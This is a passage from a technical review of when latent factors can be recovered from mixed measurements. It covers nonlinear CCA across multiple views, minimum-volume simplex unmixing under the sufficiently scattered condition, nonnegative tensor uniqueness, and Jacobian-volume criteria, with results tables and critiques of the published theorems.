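| PCA | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Linear CCA | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Kernel CCA | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Deep CCA | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| DCCAE | 0.530 | 0.998 |
| Lyu and Fu | 0.035 | 0.064 |

Removing the zero-mean constraint raised the distance for Lyu and Fu's method from 0.035 to 0.998, so the constant solution is a danger in practice.

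Some of the advantage of Lyu and Fu's method comes from needing less data. With 5,000 samples, its distance was 0.017, compared with 0.18 for DCCAE. DCCAE's distance fell from 0.82 with 500 samples to 0.12 with 10,000, so a method that doesn't assume separate channel distortions can also get close in this setting.

Stronger distortion was harder to remove. With three shared and two private factors and the distortion x + αx³ in every channel, the distance was 0.019 for α = 0.1, 0.16 for α = 0.5 and 0.35 for α = 1. The theorem applies equally to all three cases, because all three distortions are invertible. The distance probably grew because the same networks and training time were no longer enough.

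### Digits and brain recordings

Lyu and Fu also tested the method on images of 2,000 handwritten digits. The views were three sets of features computed from the same images: Fourier coefficients, Karhunen-Loève coefficients and Zernike moments. They clustered the learned outputs and compared the clusters with the ten digits. With the Karhunen-Loève and Zernike views, the method's accuracy was 70% and 66%, depending on which view supplied the output. Linear CCA reached 69% and 64%, and the other nonlinear methods reached at most 64% and 62%. With the Fourier and Zernike views, kernel CCA was slightly better than Lyu and Fu's method. Using all three views raised their method's accuracy to between 74% and 77%. Lyu and Fu acknowledge that the post-nonlinear model may not be accurate for such images.

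The improvement was much larger on brain recordings. The task was the same as in the null-space test, telling real faces from scrambled ones, but the data included 151 MEG channels as well as 130 EEG channels. Each view had 27,692 samples, from 172 events with 161 snapshots each. Lyu and Fu reduced the recordings to five shared outputs and trained two linear classifiers on them, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. The error rates below are averages over five random splits of the data, and guessing would give 50%.

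| Training / validation / test | Classifier | Raw data | Linear CCA | Deep CCA | Lyu and Fu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | SVM | 45.79% | 47.59% | 40.55% | 28.91% |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | Logistic | 46.58% | 46.84% | 38.61% | 28.44% |
| 80% / 5% / 15% | SVM | 43.70% | 40.79% | 39.43% | 32.20% |
| 80% / 5% / 15% | Logistic | 41.73% | 41.30% | 40.47% | 31.19% |

The outputs clearly contain more usable information about the pictures, but this doesn't confirm that they are the shared factors. To save computation, Lyu and Fu used one fully connected network per view instead of a separate function for each channel. Such a network can combine channels nonlinearly, so the theorems don't apply to it. Recovery under unrestricted mixing needs different assumptions.

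Unrestricted networks could also improve classification by distorting the factors. Suppose a face produces either a strongly positive or a strongly negative value of the true factor s, and a scrambled face produces a value near zero. No single threshold on s separates the two, but a threshold on s² does. Two fully connected networks can match their outputs as perfectly when both produce s² as when both produce s, and a linear classifier would do better with s².

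If snapshots from the same event were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could also do well partly by recognising the event, because such snapshots resemble one another. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the individual factors had been recovered, since applying an invertible linear map to the outputs doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

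## Separating the factors with simplex geometry

After a successful correction, the data are a linear mixture of shares, x = As. The shares are dependent, so ICA can't separate them, but they can be recovered from the geometry of the data. A pixel of pure water has s = (1, 0, 0), so its x is the first column of A, and every other pixel is a weighted average of the columns. With three materials, the data therefore lie in a triangle with the columns of A at its corners. With K materials, they lie in a simplex with K corners. If the columns are linearly independent, each point in the simplex is a weighted average of the corners in only one way, so an analyst who finds the corners can compute the shares of every pixel.

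Many triangles contain the same data. Enlarging the correct triangle, for instance, gives another exact fit. The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing one, and that rule gives the correct triangle only if the data spread widely enough.

### Pure samples

The easiest case is separability, where each material has at least one sample that contains only that material. The corners are then data points, and the analyst can find them by picking the K samples that span the largest volume. In remote sensing, this is called the pure-pixel assumption. The equivalent in topic modelling is that every topic has an "anchor word" that appears in no other topic.

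Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) note in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that separability often fails in practice. For example, every pixel in a coarse image of a marsh may contain some water, soil and vegetation.

### The sufficiently scattered condition

A weaker condition is enough. Let S be the matrix whose columns are the share vectors of the samples, and let cone(S) be the set of all combinations of these columns with nonnegative weights. The first part of the sufficiently scattered condition is that cone(S) contains the cone

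C = {x : x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1) ‖x‖}.

This is easier to picture if we look only at points whose entries sum to one. The inequality then becomes ‖x‖ ≤ 1/√(K − 1), which describes a ball around the centre of the simplex. For K = 3, this ball is the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches the sides at their midpoints (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). When restricted to points whose entries sum to one, cone(S) becomes the convex hull of the samples, which has to contain the whole circle.

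Because the circle touches every side of the triangle, the band has to run along every side near its midpoint. That takes at least two samples on each side, with the midpoint between them. With K materials, each material has to be absent from at least K − 1 samples. No sample has to be pure, however. The six samples given by the orderings of (0.7, 0.3, 0) are enough for three materials.

The second part of the condition rules out ties between triangles of equal area. In the geometric form given in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025), the band may touch the circle only at the three midpoints. If we change 0.7 and 0.3 in the six samples to 2/3 and 1/3, the samples form a regular hexagon, and the circle touches all six of its sides. Three of these sides lie along the true triangle.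 Extending the other three gives an upside-down triangle of the same size that also contains all the data. The shares it assigns are 2/3 − s₁, 2/3 − s₂ and 2/3 − s₃, so the pixel (2/3, 1/3, 0) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3). Each recovered factor falls when the true one rises, and we can't identify the true triangle by comparing areas.

*Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) proves that the method described next can recover the materials from samples of this kind. Suppose that for every ordered pair of materials, some pixel contains only those two, with more of the first than of the second. With four or more materials, this is enough for recovery. With three, the larger share must also exceed 2/3 in every such pixel. With two, the simplex is a line segment, and the method works only if the data include both endpoints,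 which are pure samples.

### Choosing the smallest simplex

In the 1990s, M. D. Craig proposed a rule for remote sensing: choose the smallest simplex that contains the data. In matrix form, volume minimisation finds a matrix B of corners and a matrix H of shares that give the simplex with the smallest volume, subject to X = BH, with the entries of H nonnegative and each column of H summing to one. By the theorem, if A and S both have rank K and S is sufficiently scattered, the only solution is B = A and H = S, apart from the order of the materials.

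Preferring small simplices also has a statistical justification when the shares are uniformly distributed over the simplex. The density at each data point is then one divided by the simplex's volume, so the smallest simplex that contains the data has the highest likelihood.

The proof follows a determinant argument by Fu and colleagues and compares the true solution with any other exact fit. Since both have rank K, H = TS and B = AT⁻¹ for some invertible matrix T. The volume of the new simplex is the true volume divided by |det T|, so it is smaller only if |det T| > 1. We write t_k for row k of T and σ_k for the sum of its entries.

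1. The new shares are nonnegative, so t_kᵀs ≥ 0 for every sample and therefore for every point in the hull, including the inscribed ball. Working out the smallest value of t_kᵀx on the ball shows that this requires ‖t_k‖ ≤ σ_k.
2. By Hadamard's inequality, |det T| is at most the product of the lengths ‖t_k‖, so it is at most the product of the σ_k.
3. The new shares sum to one in every sample, so every column of T sums to one and the σ_k add up to K. Nonnegative numbers with an average of one have a product of at most one.

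So |det T| ≤ 1, and no simplex is smaller than the true one. A tie requires every inequality to be an equality, so ‖t_k‖ = σ_k = 1 for every row. The tie-breaking requirement then leaves only rows with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so T only reorders the materials.

Lin and colleagues reached the result geometrically. Mixing by A multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so it is enough to study the shares. For K = 3, the smallest triangles around a circle are equilateral, and there are infinitely many because rotating one gives another. Samples outside the circle, towards the corners, prevent this rotation. If all the samples lie inside the circle, the triangle can still rotate, and Lin and colleagues prove that recovery then fails for any K of three or more.

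### When the smallest simplex is the wrong one

Suppose that every pixel contains at least 10% of each material, and that the pixels otherwise cover all possible mixtures. The triangle with corners (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then contains all the data. Its sides are 0.7 times as long as those of the true triangle, so it has 49% of the area, and volume minimisation will select it. This triangle fits the data exactly, but its "water" corner is a blend of 80% water, 10% soil and 10% vegetation. A pixel with true shares (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is therefore assigned (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), and a pixel with 10% soil appears to have none.

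The returned materials are all blends, but the returned shares are less wrong. Each returned share is (s_k − 0.1)/0.7, which depends only on the true share s_k, so ranking pixels by water content would still give the correct order.

We can't count on this. Suppose instead that every pixel has at least as much soil as water, and that the pixels cover all mixtures that satisfy this rule. The data then fill a triangle with half the area of the true one, and its corners are an even blend of water and soil, pure soil, and pure vegetation. The recovered shares are 2s₁, s₂ − s₁ and s₃, so the pixel (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The second factor is soil minus water, much like the difference between two voices in the unconstrained linear mixture.

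Both failures can occur even when the distortions are removed correctly. The second-derivative argument only requires that the shares can vary a little in every direction, which they can in both examples. Separating the factors also requires samples on the boundary of the simplex.

### The linear map left by the correction

The correction step leaves an unknown slope and constant in each channel, so the analyst sees WAs instead of As, where W is an unknown matrix. Yang and colleagues point out that volume minimisation still recovers the shares if W is invertible, but it returns WA instead of A.

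In the earlier three-channel example, a successful correction could return −p, q and 2p + r, where the first channel has the wrong sign. Volume minimisation would then give water the spectrum (−1, 0, 2) instead of (1, 0, 2). Water can't reflect a negative amount of light, so this spectrum can't be used to look up the material in a library, but every pixel's share of water is still correct.

Plain nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which requires only that both factors be nonnegative, can't be used here because the corrected channels may be negative. Even without distortion, its uniqueness theorem requires the rows of A to be sufficiently scattered too, and so to contain many zeros, but most materials reflect some light at every wavelength.

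If the factors are nonnegative but don't sum to one, the usual remedy is to divide each sample by its total, which works only when A is nonnegative. Fu and colleagues avoid this by requiring each factor's values to sum to one across all the samples. This loses no generality, since we can rescale a factor and its column of A. It also shortens the proof, because every σ_k is then one. They tested the idea with five factors, 200 channels and 200 samples, and set 35% of the factors' values to zero at random. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered factors over 50 trials.

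| Mixing matrix | Plain NMF | Volume minimisation after dividing by totals | Fu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonnegative, 35% zeros | 0.000055 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Nonnegative, no zeros | 0.015 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Gaussian | 0.75 | 1.04 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Ordinary volume minimisation failed in the last row because dividing by totals doesn't work when A has negative entries. True proportions don't need this division, so this failure doesn't apply to them.

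### Can the analyst check the condition?

Checking whether a given matrix of shares is sufficiently scattered is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) gives the first exact algorithm, which is practical when K is small. The algorithm first checks, using only linear programming, whether the hull contains the points where the ball touches the simplex, which for K = 3 are the midpoints of the sides. If the shares pass, it looks for the longest vector x whose entries sum to one and for which xᵀs ≥ 0 in every sample. Such a vector is a possible row of the matrix T in the proof. The condition holds if the greatest length is one and only vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reach it.

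With random shares and ten times as many samples as factors, runs on up to ten factors took at most 6.3 seconds on average. Most runs on 20 factors reached the five-minute limit when each sample contained 4 to 14 of the factors. Gillis and Luce also applied volume minimisation to five well-known hyperspectral images and checked the resulting shares. Each check took less than 15 seconds.

| Image | Materials | Easy test | Full condition |
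| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samson | 3 | Failed | Failed |
| Terrain | 4 | Passed | Failed |
| Jasper Ridge | 4 | Passed | Passed |
| Urban | 6 | Passed | Passed |
| San Diego airport | 7 | Passed | Passed |

The theorem is about the true shares, but the analyst can only check the computed ones. In both examples of a wrong triangle, the computed shares would pass the check because the data fill the wrong triangle up to its corners. Volume minimisation pulls the sides of the simplex in until they touch the data, so it produces zeros even if every true share is positive. A pass shows that no other simplex as small fits the reconstructed data, but it doesn't show that the corners are real materials.

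A failure can be more informative. With no noise and a perfect optimiser, the computed shares would equal the true shares if the true shares were sufficiently scattered, and would therefore pass. A failure would then mean that the true shares are not sufficiently scattered. Real images are noisy and the optimisation is approximate, so for Samson and Terrain a failure is evidence of this but not proof.

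*Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (2026) gives a similar check for a matrix of zeros and ones that links factors to measurements. Its algorithm accepts the matrix immediately if every factor has a measurement linked to it alone, a condition that resembles separability. It rejects some other matrices by equally simple tests and passes the rest to a solver for logical constraints.

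### Noise

If the data satisfy only the sufficiently scattered condition, the smallest simplex can be far from the true one, however small the noise. In the hexagon example, the condition holds when the larger share is 0.67 instead of 2/3, but the upside-down triangle is then only about 2% larger than the true one. A small error in the data can therefore make it the smaller of the two.

Barbarino and colleagues therefore require a margin. Their expanded condition requires the hull to contain every point of the simplex with ‖x‖ ≤ 1/p, where p is smaller than √(K − 1). A smaller p makes this region larger, and p = 1 is separability. They allow each sample to lie up to a distance ε from the simplex and prove that the error in the corners is then at most proportional to √ε, so halving ε cuts the bound by 29%. Close to separability, they prove a bound with one term proportional to ε and another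 proportional to p − 1. The second term doesn't shrink with the noise.

This settled a long-standing open question, but the guarantee holds only for very small noise. The largest noise that the first theorem allows is proportional to 1/K^4.5, which is about 1/32,000 for ten materials. It is also proportional to the smallest singular value of A, which is small if two materials have similar spectra. The allowed noise falls to zero as p approaches √(K − 1). These are worst-case bounds, so volume minimisation may well tolerate more noise in practice.

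Requiring the simplex to contain every noisy sample would be worse because, according to *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes* (2025), most noisy samples in high dimensions fall outside the true simplex. The smallest simplex containing them all can therefore be far too large. For shares distributed uniformly over the simplex, the paper proves that about K²/δ² samples, times a multiplier exponential in K/SNR², are enough for an error of δ, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The multiplier is small if the signal is strong enough, but it can be enormous with many latent factors and substantial noise.

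In practice, analysts usually minimise the fitting error plus a penalty on the simplex's volume. A penalty weight that is too small leaves the simplex too large, while one that is too big shrinks it into the data.

### The wrong number of factors

The theorem also assumes that K is known. Without noise, K is the rank of the data matrix, so the analyst can compute it from the data. Noise usually gives the matrix full rank, and the analyst then has to decide which dimensions come from the factors rather than the noise.

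If the chosen K is too small, no exact fit exists, and the returned corners must combine several materials or leave one out. If K is too large, minimizing the volume no longer determines the corners. Suppose the data come from three materials and the analyst asks for four. Any four points in the plane of the data whose convex hull contains the data give an exact fit. Because the four points lie in a plane, their three-dimensional volume is zero, so all these fits tie for the minimum, however different their corners are.

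Noise can cause the same collapse even when K is correct. If two materials have nearly identical spectra, the true simplex is almost flat, and a fit that allows some error can flatten it completely. Barbarino and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the noise is small enough compared with the smallest singular value of A. For separable data, their proof requires the noise to be less than that value divided by 2√K.

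### Related nonnegative models

One can also maximise det(HHᵀ), which spreads the shares out as much as possible, instead of making the simplex small. In an exact fit, replacing H with TH multiplies this determinant by det(T)² and divides the squared volume of the corners by the same amount. The two criteria therefore have the same solutions, and *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives the same condition for uniqueness. With noise, the two methods can give different answers.

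*Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) proves that a nonnegative factorisation is unique exactly when the corresponding latent budget, end-member and topic models are unique. A uniqueness condition proved for topic models of documents therefore also applies to end-member models, which can estimate the sources of sediment in a sample of sand.

The sufficiently scattered condition is sufficient but not necessary, so data that violate it may still have a unique smallest simplex. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for the case where only the factors have to be nonnegative, but it applies to a different, convex criterion. Under this condition, the region that the samples have to surround depends on the factors' covariance and on the mixing matrix, which the analyst doesn't know.

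Nonnegativity can also strengthen the results for several views. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions*, apply separability and the sufficiently scattered condition to Tucker decompositions, which are not identifiable in general. Kruskal's theorem does not use the signs of the entries. Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, also use the fact that nonnegative terms can't cancel, so every term must be zero wherever the total is zero.

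The smallest example is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. If negative entries are allowed, it can be written as a sum of two products in infinitely many ways, because it equals QQ⁻¹ for every invertible Q. But a nonnegative product abᵀ that is zero off the diagonal can have only one nonzero entry, so the identity has only one nonnegative decomposition into two terms. In the general theorem, each group of n factors gets one score for the dimensions that its patterns span in each view and another for the constraints that zeros impose. The decomposition is unique among nonnegative ones with the same number of terms if the two scores add up to at least 2n − 1 for every group of two or more factors. For the identity matrix, the dimensions contribute 2 of the required 3, and the zeros contribute the rest.

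With two views, Wang and Yuan's condition reduces to separability in both, which means that in each view, every factor has at least one measurement that no other factor affects. With more views, the condition can hold for sparse tensors that fail Kruskal's condition.

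## Recovery when the mixing function has no fixed form

The methods that remove distortions assume that each channel has its own unknown function. A photograph doesn't fit this model, because moving a lamp changes every pixel by an amount that depends on where the objects are. For such data the model is x = f(s), where x is the measurements, s is the factors, and f is smooth and invertible but otherwise unknown. Assuming that the factors are independent isn't enough to recover them, so the analyst needs either more views or a condition on how the factors influence the measurements.

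### Two views that share factors exactly

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, keep the shared factors s and private factors c of the matched views, but let each view be any smooth, invertible function of them:

x⁽¹⁾ = g₁(s, c⁽¹⁾) and x⁽²⁾ = g₂(s, c⁽²⁾).

The three blocks s, c⁽¹⁾ and c⁽²⁾ must be independent of one another, but factors within a block may depend on each other in any way. The analyst trains an invertible network for each view, splits its outputs into a shared part and a private part, and makes the shared parts of the two views as correlated as possible. Within each view, the shared outputs must have zero mean and unit variance and be uncorrelated with one another. The analyst must also know the number of shared factors.

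With unlimited data, the shared outputs of both views equal γ(s), where γ is an unknown invertible function. The first view's shared output can depend only on s and c⁽¹⁾, and the second view's only on s and c⁽²⁾. If the two outputs are always equal, changing c⁽¹⁾ alone can't change the second output, so it can't change the first one either. The same argument applies to c⁽²⁾, so both outputs depend on s alone. Because the networks are invertible, the shared outputs can't both equal s², as they could with unrestricted networks.

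However, s³ passes every test that s passes, and both views could return two shared factors stirred together.

Lyu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why some forms of self-supervised learning work. Methods such as Barlow Twins create two views of an image by cropping it, rotating it or adding noise, and train a network to give correlated outputs for both. The random alterations are then the private factors, which we can reasonably assume are independent of the image's content. The shared block contains everything the alterations leave intact, so if they never change the lighting, the lighting is a shared factor, like the identity of the object.

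A second theorem by Lyu and colleagues states that if the private outputs must also be independent of the shared ones, the private outputs are an invertible function of the private factors c alone. This is correct when a view has one private factor. For any fixed s, the output is then strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in c. Since the output's distribution can't depend on s, the function from c to the output can't either.

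With two or more private factors, the statement can fail. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let the network rotate the pair by 90° × s. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every angle, so the output is independent of s and meets all the constraints. But the network maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) when s = 0 and to (0, 1) when s = 1. Lyu and colleagues want to generate new data by combining the shared part of one sample with the private part of another, and here the result would have the wrong private factors.

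### Two views that share factors with noise

The model above requires both views to contain exactly the same s. Gács and Körner studied this strict kind of sharing in 1973 and, according to Karakasis and Saad, found that two variables have nothing in common in this sense for most distributions of practical interest. If each measurement adds its own noise to a factor before the mixing, only a constant function of one view can exactly equal a function of the other. However, such noise can make a stronger form of recovery possible.

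Han, Matthes and Shen (2025), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors*, give each view its own source vector:

z = u + e and z′ = u + e′,

where u is shared and the noise terms e and e′ are private. The observations are x⁽¹⁾ = g₁(z) and x⁽²⁾ = g₂(z′), with unknown invertible functions g₁ and g₂. Because the networks are flexible, they can turn x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾ into practically any functions of z and z′. We can therefore ignore the mixing and ask which functions of z and z′ are most correlated.

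Suppose that z and z′ are single numbers, jointly Gaussian with mean zero, unit variance and correlation ρ. We can write

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) w,

where w is a standard Gaussian independent of z. For a given z, the average of z′² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the average of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). The correlation between the squares is therefore ρ². If ρ = 0.8, squaring both sources lowers their correlation to 0.64.

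The same happens with higher powers, provided that we first remove the part of each power that lower ones already explain. The results are the Hermite polynomials, which after scaling to unit variance begin

ψ₁ = z, ψ₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and ψ₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

These are uncorrelated with one another. Across the two views, the polynomials of degree n have correlation ρⁿ, while those of different degrees have correlation zero. Any function of z with mean zero and unit variance is a sum a₁ψ₁ + a₂ψ₂ + …, where the squares of the weights add up to one. If the second view's function has weights b₁, b₂ and so on, the correlation between the two functions is

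a₁b₁ρ + a₂b₂ρ² + a₃b₃ρ³ + …

For ρ between 0 and 1, this sum is at most ρ, and it reaches ρ only if both functions are linear. For example, cubing both sources gives a correlation of (9ρ + 6ρ³)/15, or 0.68 when ρ = 0.8. Maximising the correlation therefore undoes the mixing, apart from the sign. If the views shared the factor exactly, as in the model of Lyu and colleagues, ρ and all its powers would be 1, so maximising the correlation couldn't exclude s³.

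With d factors, let the correlations between the matched coordinates of z and z′ be ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρ_d. A product of polynomials in different coordinates has a correlation equal to the product of the corresponding powers. CCA with d outputs selects the d functions with the highest correlations, and these may not all be linear:

| ρ₁ and ρ₂ | Highest correlations | Two outputs contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
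| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 (z₁), 0.7 (z₂), 0.64 (z₁²) | z₁ and z₂ |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 (z₁), 0.81 (z₁²), 0.73 (cubic in z₁), 0.7 (z₂) | z₁ and z₁² |

In the second case, CCA misses z₂ entirely. Han and colleagues therefore require the smallest correlation to exceed the square of the largest, ρ_d > ρ₁². Under this condition, if z and z′ are jointly Gaussian and each has uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance, the optimal outputs for the first view are

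Q(z − μ),

where μ is the mean of z and Q is an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. The second view has the same form with its own Q.

The theorem also requires whitening: each view's outputs must be uncorrelated and have unit variance. Without this constraint, both outputs in the first example could be copies of z₁, which would give a total correlation of 1.6 instead of 1.5.

As with exactly matched views, rotating the outputs leaves the criterion unchanged. If the correlations all differ, applying linear CCA to the outputs determines the axes up to sign. These axes match the factors only if each factor correlates only with its counterpart in the other view. When u, e and e′ have the same distribution, as in the basic model, every correlation is ½ and linear CCA doesn't help. Han and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on contrastive learning, which trains networks to distinguish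 matching pairs of views from mismatched ones, recovers the individual factors.

The theorem recovers z, not the shared part u. In linear CCA, private factors have their own directions and can be cancelled. Here the private noise e is part of each coordinate before mixing, so nothing in the first view separates it from u. With a correlation of ½, half the variance of every recovered coordinate is private noise.

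The result also depends heavily on the latent distribution. Suppose z is a standard Gaussian and z′ equals z or −z with equal probability. Both are Gaussian, but they are not jointly Gaussian. They are uncorrelated but have identical squares, so CCA would return z². Han and colleagues extend the argument to gamma, Poisson, negative binomial and hypergeometric distributions, which have their own families of orthogonal polynomials.

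The first test of the theory used ten factors and two randomly generated, approximately invertible networks as the mixing functions. A second test used rendered images of an object with seven varying properties, in colour for one view and in grey for the other. The table shows the share of variance in the true factors explained by a linear regression on the first view's outputs.

| Method | Ten Gaussian factors | Rendered images |
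| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep CCA | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| W-MSE | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| SwAV | 33.0% | 22.5% |
| Deep generalised CCA | 21.9% | 0.4% |
| VICReg | 14.5% | 22.3% |

Deep CCA and W-MSE are the two methods that enforce whitening exactly. Han and colleagues conclude that whitening is the key component, but the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The test of the correlation condition changed only the correlations, so it isolates their effect better. When ρ_d was less than ρ₁², at least one direction remained unrecovered.

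With a fixed dataset, the explained variance passed 90% only at about 500,000 samples. Recovery was good with up to 20 factors but became less stable with 30 and 40.

### Three or more views

With more than two views, the analyst can look for what they all have in common. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, give view i the source

z_i = A_i u + e_i,

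where u and e_i contain independent standard Gaussians. Each view then passes its source through its own unknown invertible function. A factor doesn't reach view i if its column in A_i is zero. Earlier work on partial observability had studied views that each contain only some of the factors.

For each pair of views, the polynomial argument identifies the directions in z_i that correlate with z_j, up to a rotation. This again requires the pair's smallest nonzero correlation to exceed the square of its largest. The analyst then averages the projections onto these pairwise subspaces and keeps only the directions with eigenvalue 1, which are those that view i shares with every other view. All other directions have smaller eigenvalues.

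A third view can remove the power-supply hum that two-view CCA incorrectly identifies as a shared factor of the EEG and MEG. Suppose the third instrument is battery-powered and records the brain's response but not the hum. If the response and the hum occupy perpendicular directions in the whitened EEG source, the average of the two projections has eigenvalue 1 for the response and ½ for the hum, so the filter removes the hum.

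This eliminates only private directions, although Han and colleagues describe it as eliminating private variation. The noise that e_i adds to a shared direction stays in the output. A direction that passes the filter may also contain no factor common to all the views. For example, one coordinate of the first view may contain the sum of two factors, one shared only with the second view and the other only with the third. The filter keeps this coordinate because it correlates with both of the other views.

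The main theorem for several views is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the networks have infinitely many outputs. With unlimited outputs, the representation can include every function of the correlated coordinates, so it must contain the linear ones, but the theorem doesn't specify where. The version with finitely many outputs is more useful for a single pair of views because the linear functions have the highest correlations, though the analyst still has to know how many linear functions there are.

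Han and colleagues state that the finite version for several views follows in the same way. But the proof requires every pair of views to reach its own optimum at the same time, and a network with few outputs may not be able to achieve this. Training a separate pair of networks for each pair of views would avoid this problem.

For fixed networks and n samples, Han and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a pairwise subspace. The bound is proportional to 1/√n and inversely proportional to the gap between the weakest linear correlation and the strongest nonlinear one. This gap can be as small as 0.06 when the linear correlations are 0.8 and 0.7, but it is at least 0.25 when both are 0.5. The first case can therefore need about 17 times as many samples for the same bound. The bound doesn't cover the error from training the networks.

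In simulations with three views and five-dimensional sources, the average angle between the true and recovered subspaces was about 5 degrees, and the largest was about 8. On rendered images with 11 factors, the average was about 8 degrees and the largest about 10. W-MSE and a contrastive method did almost equally well, while Barlow Twins had average angles above 30 degrees. Han and colleagues leave sources that lack some of the factors to future work, although the filter has something to remove only in those cases.

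### One view and the geometry of influence

Nguyen and Fu need only one view and make no assumption about whether the factors are independent. Their condition concerns the Jacobian J(s), the matrix of partial derivatives ∂x_i/∂s_j. Row i is the gradient of feature i, which gives that feature's rate of change with respect to each factor. J(s) equals A everywhere when the mixture is linear, but varies with s when it is nonlinear.

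With two factors, if every gradient (v₁, v₂) at some point s satisfies |v₁| + |v₂| ≤ 1, the gradients lie in a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The largest ellipse inside the diamond is a circle of radius 0.71, which touches the sides at their midpoints. The influences are sufficiently diverse if the convex hull of the gradients contains this circle and the hull's boundary touches the circle only at those four midpoints.

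In general, the diamond becomes the region

|v₁|/w₁ + … + |v_d|/w_d ≤ 1,

where the weights w_j can vary with s, and the circle becomes the ellipsoid of largest volume inside it. This resembles the sufficiently scattered condition on shares, but it applies to the rows of the Jacobian and not to the samples, and it has to hold at every s.

The eight gradients (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8) satisfy the condition. Every feature in this example depends on both factors, so methods that assume each feature depends on only some of the factors (a sparse Jacobian) don't apply.

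Nguyen and Fu train an encoder that estimates the factors and a decoder that rebuilds x from them. Among all pairs of networks that rebuild x exactly, they choose the one that maximises the average of

log det(ĴᵀĴ),

where Ĵ is the decoder's Jacobian. This determinant is the squared volume spanned by the columns of Ĵ. The absolute values in each row of Ĵ must sum to at most a constant C, since otherwise the volume could grow without limit.

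At a single point, any competing solution has the Jacobian JT for some invertible matrix T. If we first rescale the factors so that the weights equal C, the new gradients must stay inside the same region as the old ones. The transformed ellipsoid must therefore also fit inside that region. The original ellipsoid is already the largest that fits, so |det T| ≤ 1. If |det T| = 1, T must map the ellipsoid onto itself, and the requirement on where the hull touches the ellipsoid then allows only reordering and changes of sign.

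For example, rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the gradient (0.8, 0.2) into (0.71, −0.42), whose absolute values sum to 1.13. Satisfying the constraint then requires shrinking all the gradients, which reduces the volume by 22%. If all the gradients were (±0.5, ±0.5), the condition would fail. The rotation would then allow the volume to double, and the criterion would return s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ as the factors.

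The theorem states that each output is an invertible function of a single factor, so only the order of the factors and these one-variable functions remain unknown. The proof applies the argument at every s and uses continuity to show that the order can't change between points.

This last step needs a condition that Nguyen and Fu don't state. At each point, the best solution rescales factor j in proportion to its weight w_j. If w₁ depends only on s₁, some function of s₁ has the right slope everywhere. But if s₂ determines how strongly s₁ affects the features, no function of s₁ alone has the right slope everywhere. If s₁ also stays close to zero, the coordinate w₁(s₂)s₁ can come closer to the maximum than any function of s₁, so an output that mixes the two factors scores higher on the criterion. The theorem holds if each weight depends only on its own factor.

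The condition is also stricter than necessary in implying that each factor raises some features and lowers others, and that there are at least 2d features. The analyst could add −x_i to the data for every feature x_i, which would give every gradient an opposite. The criterion would keep the same solutions, because the added features don't affect the constraint and only multiply the determinant by a constant.

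Nguyen and Fu tested the method on mixtures made by random neural networks. With five factors and 60 features, the average R² between the true and estimated factors was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A method that favours sparse Jacobians reached 0.60, one that favours perpendicular columns reached 0.53, and an ordinary autoencoder reached 0.47. With three factors, the advantage depended on the number of features:

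| Features | Nguyen and Fu | Sparse Jacobian | Perpendicular columns | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The theorem also covers harder mixtures than these. In half of the features, Nguyen and Fu kept one factor and scaled each of the others down to at most 0.2% of its size, so those features depended almost entirely on a single factor. They also tuned every method on separate data with known factors, data that an analyst working with real mixtures wouldn't have.

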